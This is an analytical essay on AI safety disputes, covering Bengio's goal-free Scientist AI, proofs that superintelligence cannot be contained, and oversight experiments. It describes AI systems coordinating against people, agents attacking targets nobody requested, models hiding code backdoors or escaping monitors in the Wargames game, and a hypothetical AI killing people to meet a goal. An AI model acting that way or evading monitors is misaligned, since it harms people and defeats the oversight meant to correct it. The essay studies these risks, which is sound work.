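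Yudkowsky also warns that the systems might cooperate with each other against people. *AI safety mindset* refers to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game played once in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Researchers have proved that some computer programs can cooperate in this game if each can read the other's code. Yudkowsky therefore expects superintelligences to find ways to coordinate.

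That result shows that programs designed to cooperate can do so, not that rival systems with different aims would side with each other against their developers. However, having many systems is a weaker safeguard if they are copies of one model or share a training method, since a flaw in one is then likely to be in the others. Bengio's condition that the systems be both diverse and safe is hard to meet, because developers would first have to solve much of the alignment problem.

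### If AI speeds up AI research

Gradual progress helps only if people have time to act on what they learn. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill says his best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year would bring as much progress as three to five years at current rates. He puts the probability of a much larger acceleration at 10 to 20 per cent.

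Suppose, with invented figures, that a new generation of models takes 26 weeks to develop, and that investigating a serious failure, fixing it and testing the fix takes 12 weeks. The fix is ready well before the next generation. If research speeds up fourfold but the fix still takes 12 weeks, a generation takes six and a half weeks, and the developer is nearly two generations ahead by the time the fix is ready. At a tenfold speed-up, it is more than four generations ahead. Each step may still be small, but engineers would be repairing models that the developer had already replaced.

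AI could speed up the repairs too, as Anthropic's automated researchers did for failures that already had benchmarks. But people would spend some of the 12 weeks deciding what to do, and Bengio notes that societies and governments adapt slowly. So acceleration would probably shorten the time between models more than the time needed to respond. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has already sped up suggests that the problem may arise before full automation.

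Even so, MacAskill rejects the book's conclusion. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent, leaning toward the lower end, and favours many partial measures, including ways to slow such an acceleration. He asks how anyone can be confident that these measures together won't be enough, and a commenter asked in reply why anyone should be confident that they will. Neither side can prove its answer, but the case for precautions requires less confidence than the case against them. Adler argues that even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of killing everyone would be far too high to tolerate if people could do anything about it.

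### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's proposed solution is to build a very capable system with no goals of its own, which he calls Scientist AI. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* reports that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop trustworthy AI, received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany in September 2026.

Scientist AI is meant to explain and predict events without having a stake in how they turn out. It would form several theories that fit the evidence, estimate how likely each is, and use them all to answer questions. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. The action would go ahead only if that probability was below a set limit.

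For example, suppose an agent at a power company wants to install a software update, and the limit is 0.2 per cent. One theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, gives the update a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a blackout. Another, with a probability of 10 per cent, gives it a 5 per cent chance. The overall estimate is

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.59%

so Scientist AI blocks the update. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would have allowed it. If Scientist AI really has no goals, it also has no reason to resist correction, so a mistake in it should be easier to repair than a mistake in a superintelligent agent.

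It would be hard to build an AI without goals and keep it that way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. The same ignorance makes it hard to guarantee that training has given it none. People could also turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would achieve some aim and then carrying out the answer. Bengio, who proposes a predictor without goals called Scientist AI, notes that Auto-GPT showed how easily people could give ChatGPT goals and let it act. When Scientist AI is used to check an agent, the agent still has goals, so the check must work even if the agent looks for actions whose harm the predictor underestimates.

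Bengio sees goals in a highly capable system as the source of the danger, but LeCun's objective-driven design depends on them. Engineers control the machine through the objectives and guardrails they give it, so in LeCun's view, removing the objectives would remove the means of control.

Both proposals use a model of the world to predict what an action will do and reject actions with bad predicted results. LeCun puts the prediction inside the machine that acts, while Bengio wants a separate predictor that isn't designed to favor any outcome. Separating them helps if engineers write the objectives badly, as Byrnes expects, but it doesn't help much if the prediction is wrong or if nobody can define "harm" precisely enough to estimate its probability.

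### Whether fixes carry over to stronger models

The best evidence on this dispute would come from checking whether fixes found on weaker models keep working on their successors. Results so far are mixed. In Anthropic's experiment, the improvements carried over to larger models. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a fix that worked on the behaviour developers tested but not everywhere. In late 2022, companies trained models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users still found that asking for forbidden content in Portuguese helped them get around the training.

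In a more informative test, developers would take a fix that worked on one model, apply it unchanged to several later generations, and count how many of the old failures came back in each. They would need to test new situations as well as the original ones, and publish the fixes that stopped working. A steady return rate of 5 per cent, however much stronger each new model was, would support LeCun and Collier, because engineers could plan for the repairs. If the rate rose from 5 to 10 to 20 per cent as the models improved, lessons from weak systems would become less useful just as failures became more dangerous.

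A steady rate would not solve the treasurer's problem, because every model in the series would be too weak to overpower its makers. But it would make it harder to claim that fixes must fail at the next step, and a rising rate would give developers a reason to stop before taking that step.

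## Whether a weaker overseer can control a stronger system

A fix that carries over to stronger models is useful only if people can tell that it worked, which is harder when the system knows more than they do. A parent who never learned French can't check a child's French homework. Some computer scientists claim to have proved that nobody could reliably check a superintelligence. Others have measured how often weaker AI models succeed in overseeing stronger ones.

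### The halting-problem argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. It starts from a very favourable case, in which people have already written a perfect set of rules for preventing harm, and asks whether a computer could apply them.

Their proof rests on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever, such as one that counts upward until it reaches the last number. Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would always be wrong. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial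 intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare this with a library catalogue that predicts whether each author will write a sequel. An author can read the prediction and do the opposite.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also solve Turing's problem:

1. Suppose there is a checker called Harm. For any program and any input, it always finishes and says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
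2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation from the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has stopped, performs an action that harms people.
4. If T stops, HaltHarm does harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether T stops, and this works for every T and I.
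6. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm, because the argument needs only the checker's answer.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful action available. A checker would then have to handle every program the machine might run, which the theorem rules out. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any question about what programs do, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can decide for every program whether it is aligned, or even whether it is superintelligent.

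The argument still has supporters. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. The paper also reports an experiment in which language models debated ten ethical topics while some participants tried to change the others' opinions. The experiment shows how easily models influence one another, but experiments like this cannot confirm a theorem about all programs.

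### What the proof leaves open

The theorem concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, and engineers rarely need one. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will pay a company's staff correctly, yet companies routinely check their payroll software. The proof also doesn't depend on the overseer being weaker, since a superintelligent checker would face the same limit if it had to judge every possible program. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that strong systems are harder to control than weak ones.

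Melo and colleagues accept the impossibility result for arbitrary programs but point out that engineers can choose what to build. They can start with components they have proved safe and combine them in ways that preserve the proof. For example, a program that does a fixed number of additions and multiplications always stops, and so does any finite chain of such programs. There are infinitely many programs of this kind, even though no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

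A checker that rejects whatever it cannot verify would never approve a harmful program, though it would also reject some harmless ones. Turing's result allows such a checker. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude it by definition, because they call a machine containable only if the control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. A checker that rejects everything is safe but useless, so the practical value of a cautious checker depends on how much useful work it lets through.

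Limiting a program's run time also helps. If a program must stop within a million steps, a checker can run it in isolation until it stops and see what it does. Melo and colleagues note that one pass through an ordinary neural network always takes a fixed number of steps. An agent that keeps calling the network until it finishes a task has no such limit unless its developer adds one.

With a limit, the question can be answered in principle, but finding the answer may take far too long. An input of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of plain text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest judging each output as it appears and replacing any bad one with a harmless default. This avoids testing every input, but someone has to write a judge that recognises bad outputs, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty.

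Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restrictions would defeat the purpose. Engineers can verify software for scheduling trains, but a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what makes a machine useful, not part of the theorem. They also acknowledge that people sensibly use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that a superintelligence would deserve the same confidence, but they say computability theory cannot settle that question, although it does rule out a universal guarantee.

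### Yampolskiy's broader claim

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He thinks the burden of proof lies with people who expect to control it. He says that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they devote many resources to it, and that nobody has published a proof that the AI control problem is solvable.

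The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled doesn't show that control is impossible, though it is a fair objection to anyone who claims certainty. Inventors spent centuries trying to build both perpetual motion machines, which cannot work, and flying machines, which eventually did. Physicists can dismiss a new perpetual motion machine without examining it because the conservation of energy applies to every machine. The halting theorem doesn't justify dismissing AI control in the same way, because it leaves open whether people could control a particular system.

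Much also depends on whether people need to control the system fully. Drivers don't fully control their cars on icy roads, but most still get home safely. The control people need depends on the potential harm, so they need far more control over a system whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from than over a car.

### Guaranteed safe AI

One research programme accepts that nobody can verify every program and tries to build systems that people can verify. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-authors include Bengio, describe three components:

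- A world model gives a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is too weak for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

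The programme also offers a way for a weak overseer to check a much stronger system. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but only a moment to check that 89 × 97 is correct. Proofs are also easier to check than to find. A powerful AI could find a proof that a design is safe, and a few hundred lines of code could check it. People would need to understand the checking code, but not the design or the proof.

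This works best when the specification is narrow and doesn't require a general definition of harm. For example, if an AI translates a program from one language to another, the specification can require that both versions behave identically. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would depend on a detailed model of the user, because advice to take up running is good for most people but dangerous for someone with an undiagnosed heart condition. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could replace harm with something measurable, such as hospital admissions, but a system told to reduce admissions might do so by making hospitals harder to reach. Byrnes raised the same difficulty about LeCun's cost module,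 and it gets worse as the planner gets stronger.

Like LeCun's guardrails, the proof is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the probability of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.01 per cent, this guaranteed minimum drops to 37 per cent after 10,000 steps, though the real probability could be higher. An agent that acts once a second would take that many steps in under three hours.

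People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the proof to hold for everything in a range of possible human behavior. A wider range makes the system safer but leaves it fewer useful actions to take.

They reply to doubts about the world model in two ways. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit, which is a real advantage. The second is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI could do great damage by predicting the results of one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every relevant effect of every action the system might take. People may also be unable to read or audit an accurate model inside an AI.

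### Measuring oversight with Elo scores

Even when nobody can prove that a system is safe, researchers can measure how well a weaker overseer does against it. Methods that help the weaker side are called scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games, each between a "Guard" that tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it.

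They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank people. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal scores, this is 50 per cent. It falls to about 24 per cent if the Guard is 200 points behind, about 9 per cent at 400 points behind (1 ÷ (1 + 10)), and 1 per cent at 800.

Each model received one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with the model's general Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point lead in general ability may produce a larger or smaller lead in a particular game, so they fitted a line to estimate how much general ability helps each side.

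In the party game Mafia, five villagers act as Guards and try to identify a secret killer by discussion and voting. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard, acting as judge, picks one. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program and the Guard inspects the code. In the role-play Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

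Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers would help. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. In an invented example, a Guard has a 24 per cent chance of beating the strongest Houdini in a single step, but the Guard at each of four smaller steps has a 10-in-11 chance. All four must succeed, so the chain works with probability (10/11)⁴, or about 68 per cent. If Houdinis have the advantage even over Guards of equal general ability, a single step is better, because extra steps mostly add chances to fail.

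The table gives their estimates for a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Estimated oversight success | Side that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guard |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the rest, partly because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success rates fall further as the gap between the overseer and the system widens. The Backdoor Code result is less alarming than its row suggests, because stronger Houdinis did better mainly by producing a working backdoor more often, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

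These figures are not forecasts for superintelligence. The models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and the Wargames result depends on what a narrator found plausible. The calculation for chains also treats each step as independent and assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it. But when a Guard catches a model misbehaving by finding a backdoor, somebody still has to fix that model before it can oversee another.

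The results differed between games. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Guards did better, while stronger Houdinis gained almost nothing. An overseer's chances therefore depend on the task as well as the gap in ability, and developers have some choice about which tasks they set.

### Later results on weak overseers

Several papers from 2026 test parts of this picture without repeating the four games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed. On programming problems with a judge smaller than the debaters, debate scored 0.140 higher than consultancy on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. With a judge the same size as the debaters, the difference fell to 0.033 because the stronger judge needed less help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*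 (2026) reports that one extra turn of debate largely made up for a weaker judge when the judge's verdicts were used for training. Both results suggest that a good procedure can partly compensate for an overseer's lack of ability.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives evidence that not every oversight failure comes from the overseer's weakness. Nine language models acted as monitors on a test that a 20-line program could pass perfectly, and they scored 30 to 49 percentage points below the best possible score. More capable models did not do detectably better, although nine models are too few to reveal a small difference. Giving seven of the models a procedure to follow cut the average shortfall from 41.1 points to 16.2, so most of the failure came from not knowing what to compare.

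The overseer in the Debate game was a language model, which may be a poor stand-in for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title. The experiment kept the debater the same and measured how much each judge knew about the topic beforehand, to distinguish what judges learned during the debate from what they already knew. If the finding holds up, experiments with AI judges could underestimate how much debate would help people.

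*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method that adjusts how cautious a group of weaker overseers is until a stronger agent breaks the rules at a chosen rate. With a target of 10 per cent, the measured rates were 9.7 per cent on software repairs and 10.9 per cent in text-based games. These results are encouraging, but the main guarantee depends on somebody learning after every step whether the agent did harm. That is a reasonable assumption for software repairs that people can test, but much less reasonable when the harm takes years to appear or nobody can undo it.

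Developers have yet to show that scalable oversight protocols work outside experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using them in production.

Whether people can oversee a particular system is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between checking its code and judging its advice. A developer could begin by having models from several years ago oversee its newest one, which would create a gap of 400 points or more without requiring a superintelligence. If the overseers did about as well as the fitted lines predict, researchers would have more reason to trust those lines at gaps that nobody can yet test.

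## The case that the hard part is institutions and incentives

People who think the hard part is institutional point mainly to problems that would remain even if alignment turned out to be technically easy. If a developer could prove that its superintelligence did exactly what its owner wanted, somebody would still have to decide whose wishes it served. Other developers could still build systems without such a proof, and a company that skipped the checks might finish first.

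### Whose goals the system would serve

If a farmer wants a river's water for his crops and a town downstream wants it for drinking, an AI system that perfectly serves one works against the other. Engineers can test whether the system does what its owner asks, but choosing the owner is a political decision.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a similar argument in Meta's August 2026 statement *The Future is for Everyone*. He says that no technology can align with everyone's opposing values at once, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others. He would instead give each person an agent that pursues that person's goals, and let the agents check one another. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now.

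Courts also need a judge and rules that bind both sides. Zuckerberg accepts that agents need legal and safety limits, but somebody has to set them, which again raises the question of whose values they should reflect. He also argues that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. That doesn't follow, because users can tell whether an agent booked the right flight but would find it much harder to spot one that behaves well only while it has nothing to gain by misbehaving.

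Bengio wants a broad and representative group to govern superhuman AI, and international organisations to develop the most powerful systems for everyone's benefit. Zuckerberg would probably see this as the concentration of power he fears.

### Why one safe design is not enough

Bengio also offers a way to estimate the risk from everyone who might use such a system. He asks people to put probabilities on four statements:

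- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: If so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: If B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

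P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that B or C happens, assuming they are independent. With invented probabilities of 50, 40, 30 and 60 per cent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.4, or 11.6 per cent. If someone invents a safe design and every careless user adopts it, P(C) falls to zero. The risk is still 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, because the design doesn't stop people who want to cause harm from building something else.

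Bengio would therefore restrict access to superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, much as governments restrict nuclear material. He estimates that cutting access a thousandfold would reduce the risk almost a thousandfold.

Zuckerberg would rather spread the technology widely, so defenders have it too. His case is strongest in computer security, where defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws. It is weaker in biology, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software patch. He admits there are few precedents for judging the biological risk and suggests controlling the physical production of harmful materials.

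### Why a careful developer may lose

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers to the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives invented profits, in billions of dollars, for one of two rival developers.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This developer is careful | 6 | 1 |
| This developer rushes | 9 | 3 |

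Each developer earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and earn 3, although they would earn 6 each if both were careful. Rushing gains a developer at most 3, so an expected fine above 3 makes being careful more profitable. A fine of 4 is enough if inspectors catch every violation, but if they catch only half, the fine must be more than 6.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also lead companies to act more responsibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.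 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and not worth a faster race.

Anthropic also changed its own rules in a competitive market. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, which Frontier Voices' *Competition* describes as a core commitment bending. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

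The pledge would have mattered most when rivals were close, because that is when a company loses most by pausing. A serious defence of the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most capable systems. But every company can say this about its rivals. Companies don't always put competition first, though. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) that the company's focus on safety included delaying its Muse model for months.

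### The 2026 calls to slow down together

If slowing down alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately across the frontier (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz reproduces the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that it was for preparations, not an immediate change of pace.

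In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the available models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Models can now deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something relevant to study. He believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

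Amodei proposes three steps. Evaluators embedded in each company would check whether it keeps its commitments, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and those countries' governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, which do not by themselves require it to slow down. Amodei says some of the coordination is legally difficult and would need government help.

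That help may come slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. He urges companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But a voluntary standard usually carries no fine, so the developer in the table could still gain by breaking it. His November essay proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

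OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants developers to agree not to cross certain thresholds until researchers can better understand and monitor AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. One of the measurements would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Pachocki didn't propose an initial limit. Perplexity alone would miss some progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

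Countries face the same dilemma as companies. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Wang on recursive self-improvement

On 22 November 2026, Wang published a post on X, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes extensively. He wrote that he could hardly imagine people staying in charge if AI systems improved themselves without limits, or controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter and more capable than they are in every field. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", he wrote. He still thinks a good future is possible, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its "default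 path".

Wang bases his view largely on a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. An Anthropic mathematician had announced the proof days earlier after working with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes Wang's conclusion that models will clearly be intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research". That doesn't follow from the proof alone, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, while much AI research depends on judging which experiments are worth doing. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

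The next day, Wang pointed to Zuckerberg's call for all developers to use the vast majority of their computing power for customers instead of self-improvement. This would limit the share of computing power that goes to self-improvement but not the amount. A company that uses 20 per cent of 5 gigawatts for self-improvement uses 1 gigawatt, but if its total grows to 20 gigawatts, the same share gives it 4. Developers could therefore keep racing under his proposal. Zuckerberg's August statement calls for building enough computing power to stay competitive at self-improvement, because he expects any developer that holds back to fall behind.

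### Accidents in which every part works

An organisation with no competitors could still lose control of an AI system through bad procedures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that engineers in safety-critical industries have used for decades. The underlying theory, System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as keeping a whole system, including its people and procedures, within set limits. An accident can happen even when every component does what its designers intended.

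System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this theory to look for dangers in four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what gives instructions, what carries them out, and how information about the results gets back.
3. For each instruction, ask whether giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time could create a hazard.
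4. Work out what could cause that to happen.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. In a simplified version with invented figures, an agent flags 1,000 suspicious messages a day and ranks them, and a human analyst has time to read the top 200. The agent works as trained and the analyst follows the procedure, but nobody reads the other 800. If the agent ranks a certain kind of threat too low, its supervisors won't find out, because they see only the messages it ranked highly. A more capable agent might make this mistake less often, but the supervisors still wouldn't know when it did. If the analyst also read a random sample of the other 800, the supervisors would get some of the missing information.

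The agency still has an off switch in this example, but its staff have stopped overseeing most of what the agent does. Barrett and colleagues cite a distinction between this passive loss of control and the active kind, in which an AI system undermines human control. Their analysis so far covers a simple control system in operation. It doesn't fully address groups of agents or self-improving systems, and they call its use for superintelligence an open question.

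### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think institutions can control AI without first aligning a hypothetical superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to spread. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and other organisations have to change how they work before they can use them. Hospitals and banks tend to make these changes slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to decide how much power to give an AI system.

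Narayanan and Kapoor put less weight on alignment because it may not prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email may be unable to distinguish an advertisement from a scam, because the wording could be identical. An email filter or a bank's fraud check has a better chance of stopping the scam. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They also oppose confining powerful AI to a few organisations, because that would create single points of failure.

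Resilience is useful even if predictions about superintelligence are wrong, since the same defences work against human criminals. But the argument from slow adoption doesn't cover AI developers, who can use a new model for their own research as soon as training ends, however slowly hospitals adopt it. Resilience also depends on people surviving the failure and keeping enough power to recover, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they would. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can refuse to give a system that much power, however intelligent it is.

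### Who would write the rules

LeCun worries that fear of AI will produce rules that suit the largest companies. In posts on X in October 2023, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. If every developer had to pay for a $5 million audit, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 per cent of it, while a rival with $50 million would spend 10 per cent. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, made a related charge against Amodei's proposal, accusing him of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

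Amodei says Anthropic has supported regulation even when this drew accusations of regulatory capture, but that doesn't answer the accusation. A better reply is that a warning can be both self-interested and true. Seat-belt manufacturers profit when seat belts become compulsory, but seat belts still save lives. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, so that the heaviest duties fall on the companies LeCun distrusts. Having no rules wouldn't guarantee competition either. Zuckerberg, who shares LeCun's worry about centralisation, warns that one self-improving system could have effective computing power greater than everyone else's combined.

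### What each view asks of institutions

The demands range from product safety standards to a halt on development. The AI Safety Newsletter describes an open letter at the strict end, which has over 50,000 signatories and supports a moratorium on superintelligence.

| View | What institutions should do | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering (LeCun) | Set safety standards, as for aircraft | The same serious accidents keep happening |
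| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Control how organisations use AI and prepare for failures | One failure spreads before anyone can contain it |
| Balance of power (Zuckerberg) | Spread access widely and help governments protect critical systems | One developer or AI system gains more power than the rest combined |
| Pacing (Amodei) | Verify that developers keep to common limits | A developer passes a limit and nobody notices |
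| Halt (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Stop anyone from building superintelligence | Someone builds it anyway |

Stricter demands generally require more information to enforce. An inspector can test a finished product after it goes on sale, but can't verify a limit on training without access to the developer's computers and records. To enforce a halt, governments would also need to know what companies and countries that never agreed to it are doing.

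## How a rogue system could arise by accident

Checking who has access to powerful models can help a government guard against deliberate misuse, but it does little to prevent accidents, because a system may come to pursue the wrong goals even when everyone involved means well. The case for audits, speed limits or a halt therefore depends partly on how such an accident could happen. Bengio's 2023 essay gives one of the clearest arguments that it could, and researchers have since looked for early signs in real models.

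### Bengio's argument

Bengio reasons roughly as follows:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people. It could copy itself onto other computers, pool what the copies learned and read far more than any human.
3. Developers already use reinforcement learning to train systems that pursue goals. With enough intelligence, such a system would be an autonomous superintelligence that sets its own subgoals.
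4. That system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals guarantee that it respects the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
5. Nobody yet knows how to provide that guarantee. Once people know how to build a superintelligence, someone could therefore build a potentially rogue one.

Bengio concludes only that harm could follow, but he argues that even a slight misalignment could matter a great deal if the system were much more powerful than people. His fourth step also sets a high standard, since few humans could guarantee that they would never do great harm if they were a thousand times more capable. "Potentially rogue" therefore covers many systems that might behave well.

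If this conclusion is right, a deliberate catastrophe requires only one person with the means and the wish to cause it. An accident requires more, because someone has to give the system an ordinary job, the system has to pursue the wrong goal or pursue the right one by unacceptable means, and people have to fail to stop it in time.

### Goals that developers state wrongly

Bengio imagines people asking an AI to fix climate change. The AI designs a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm.

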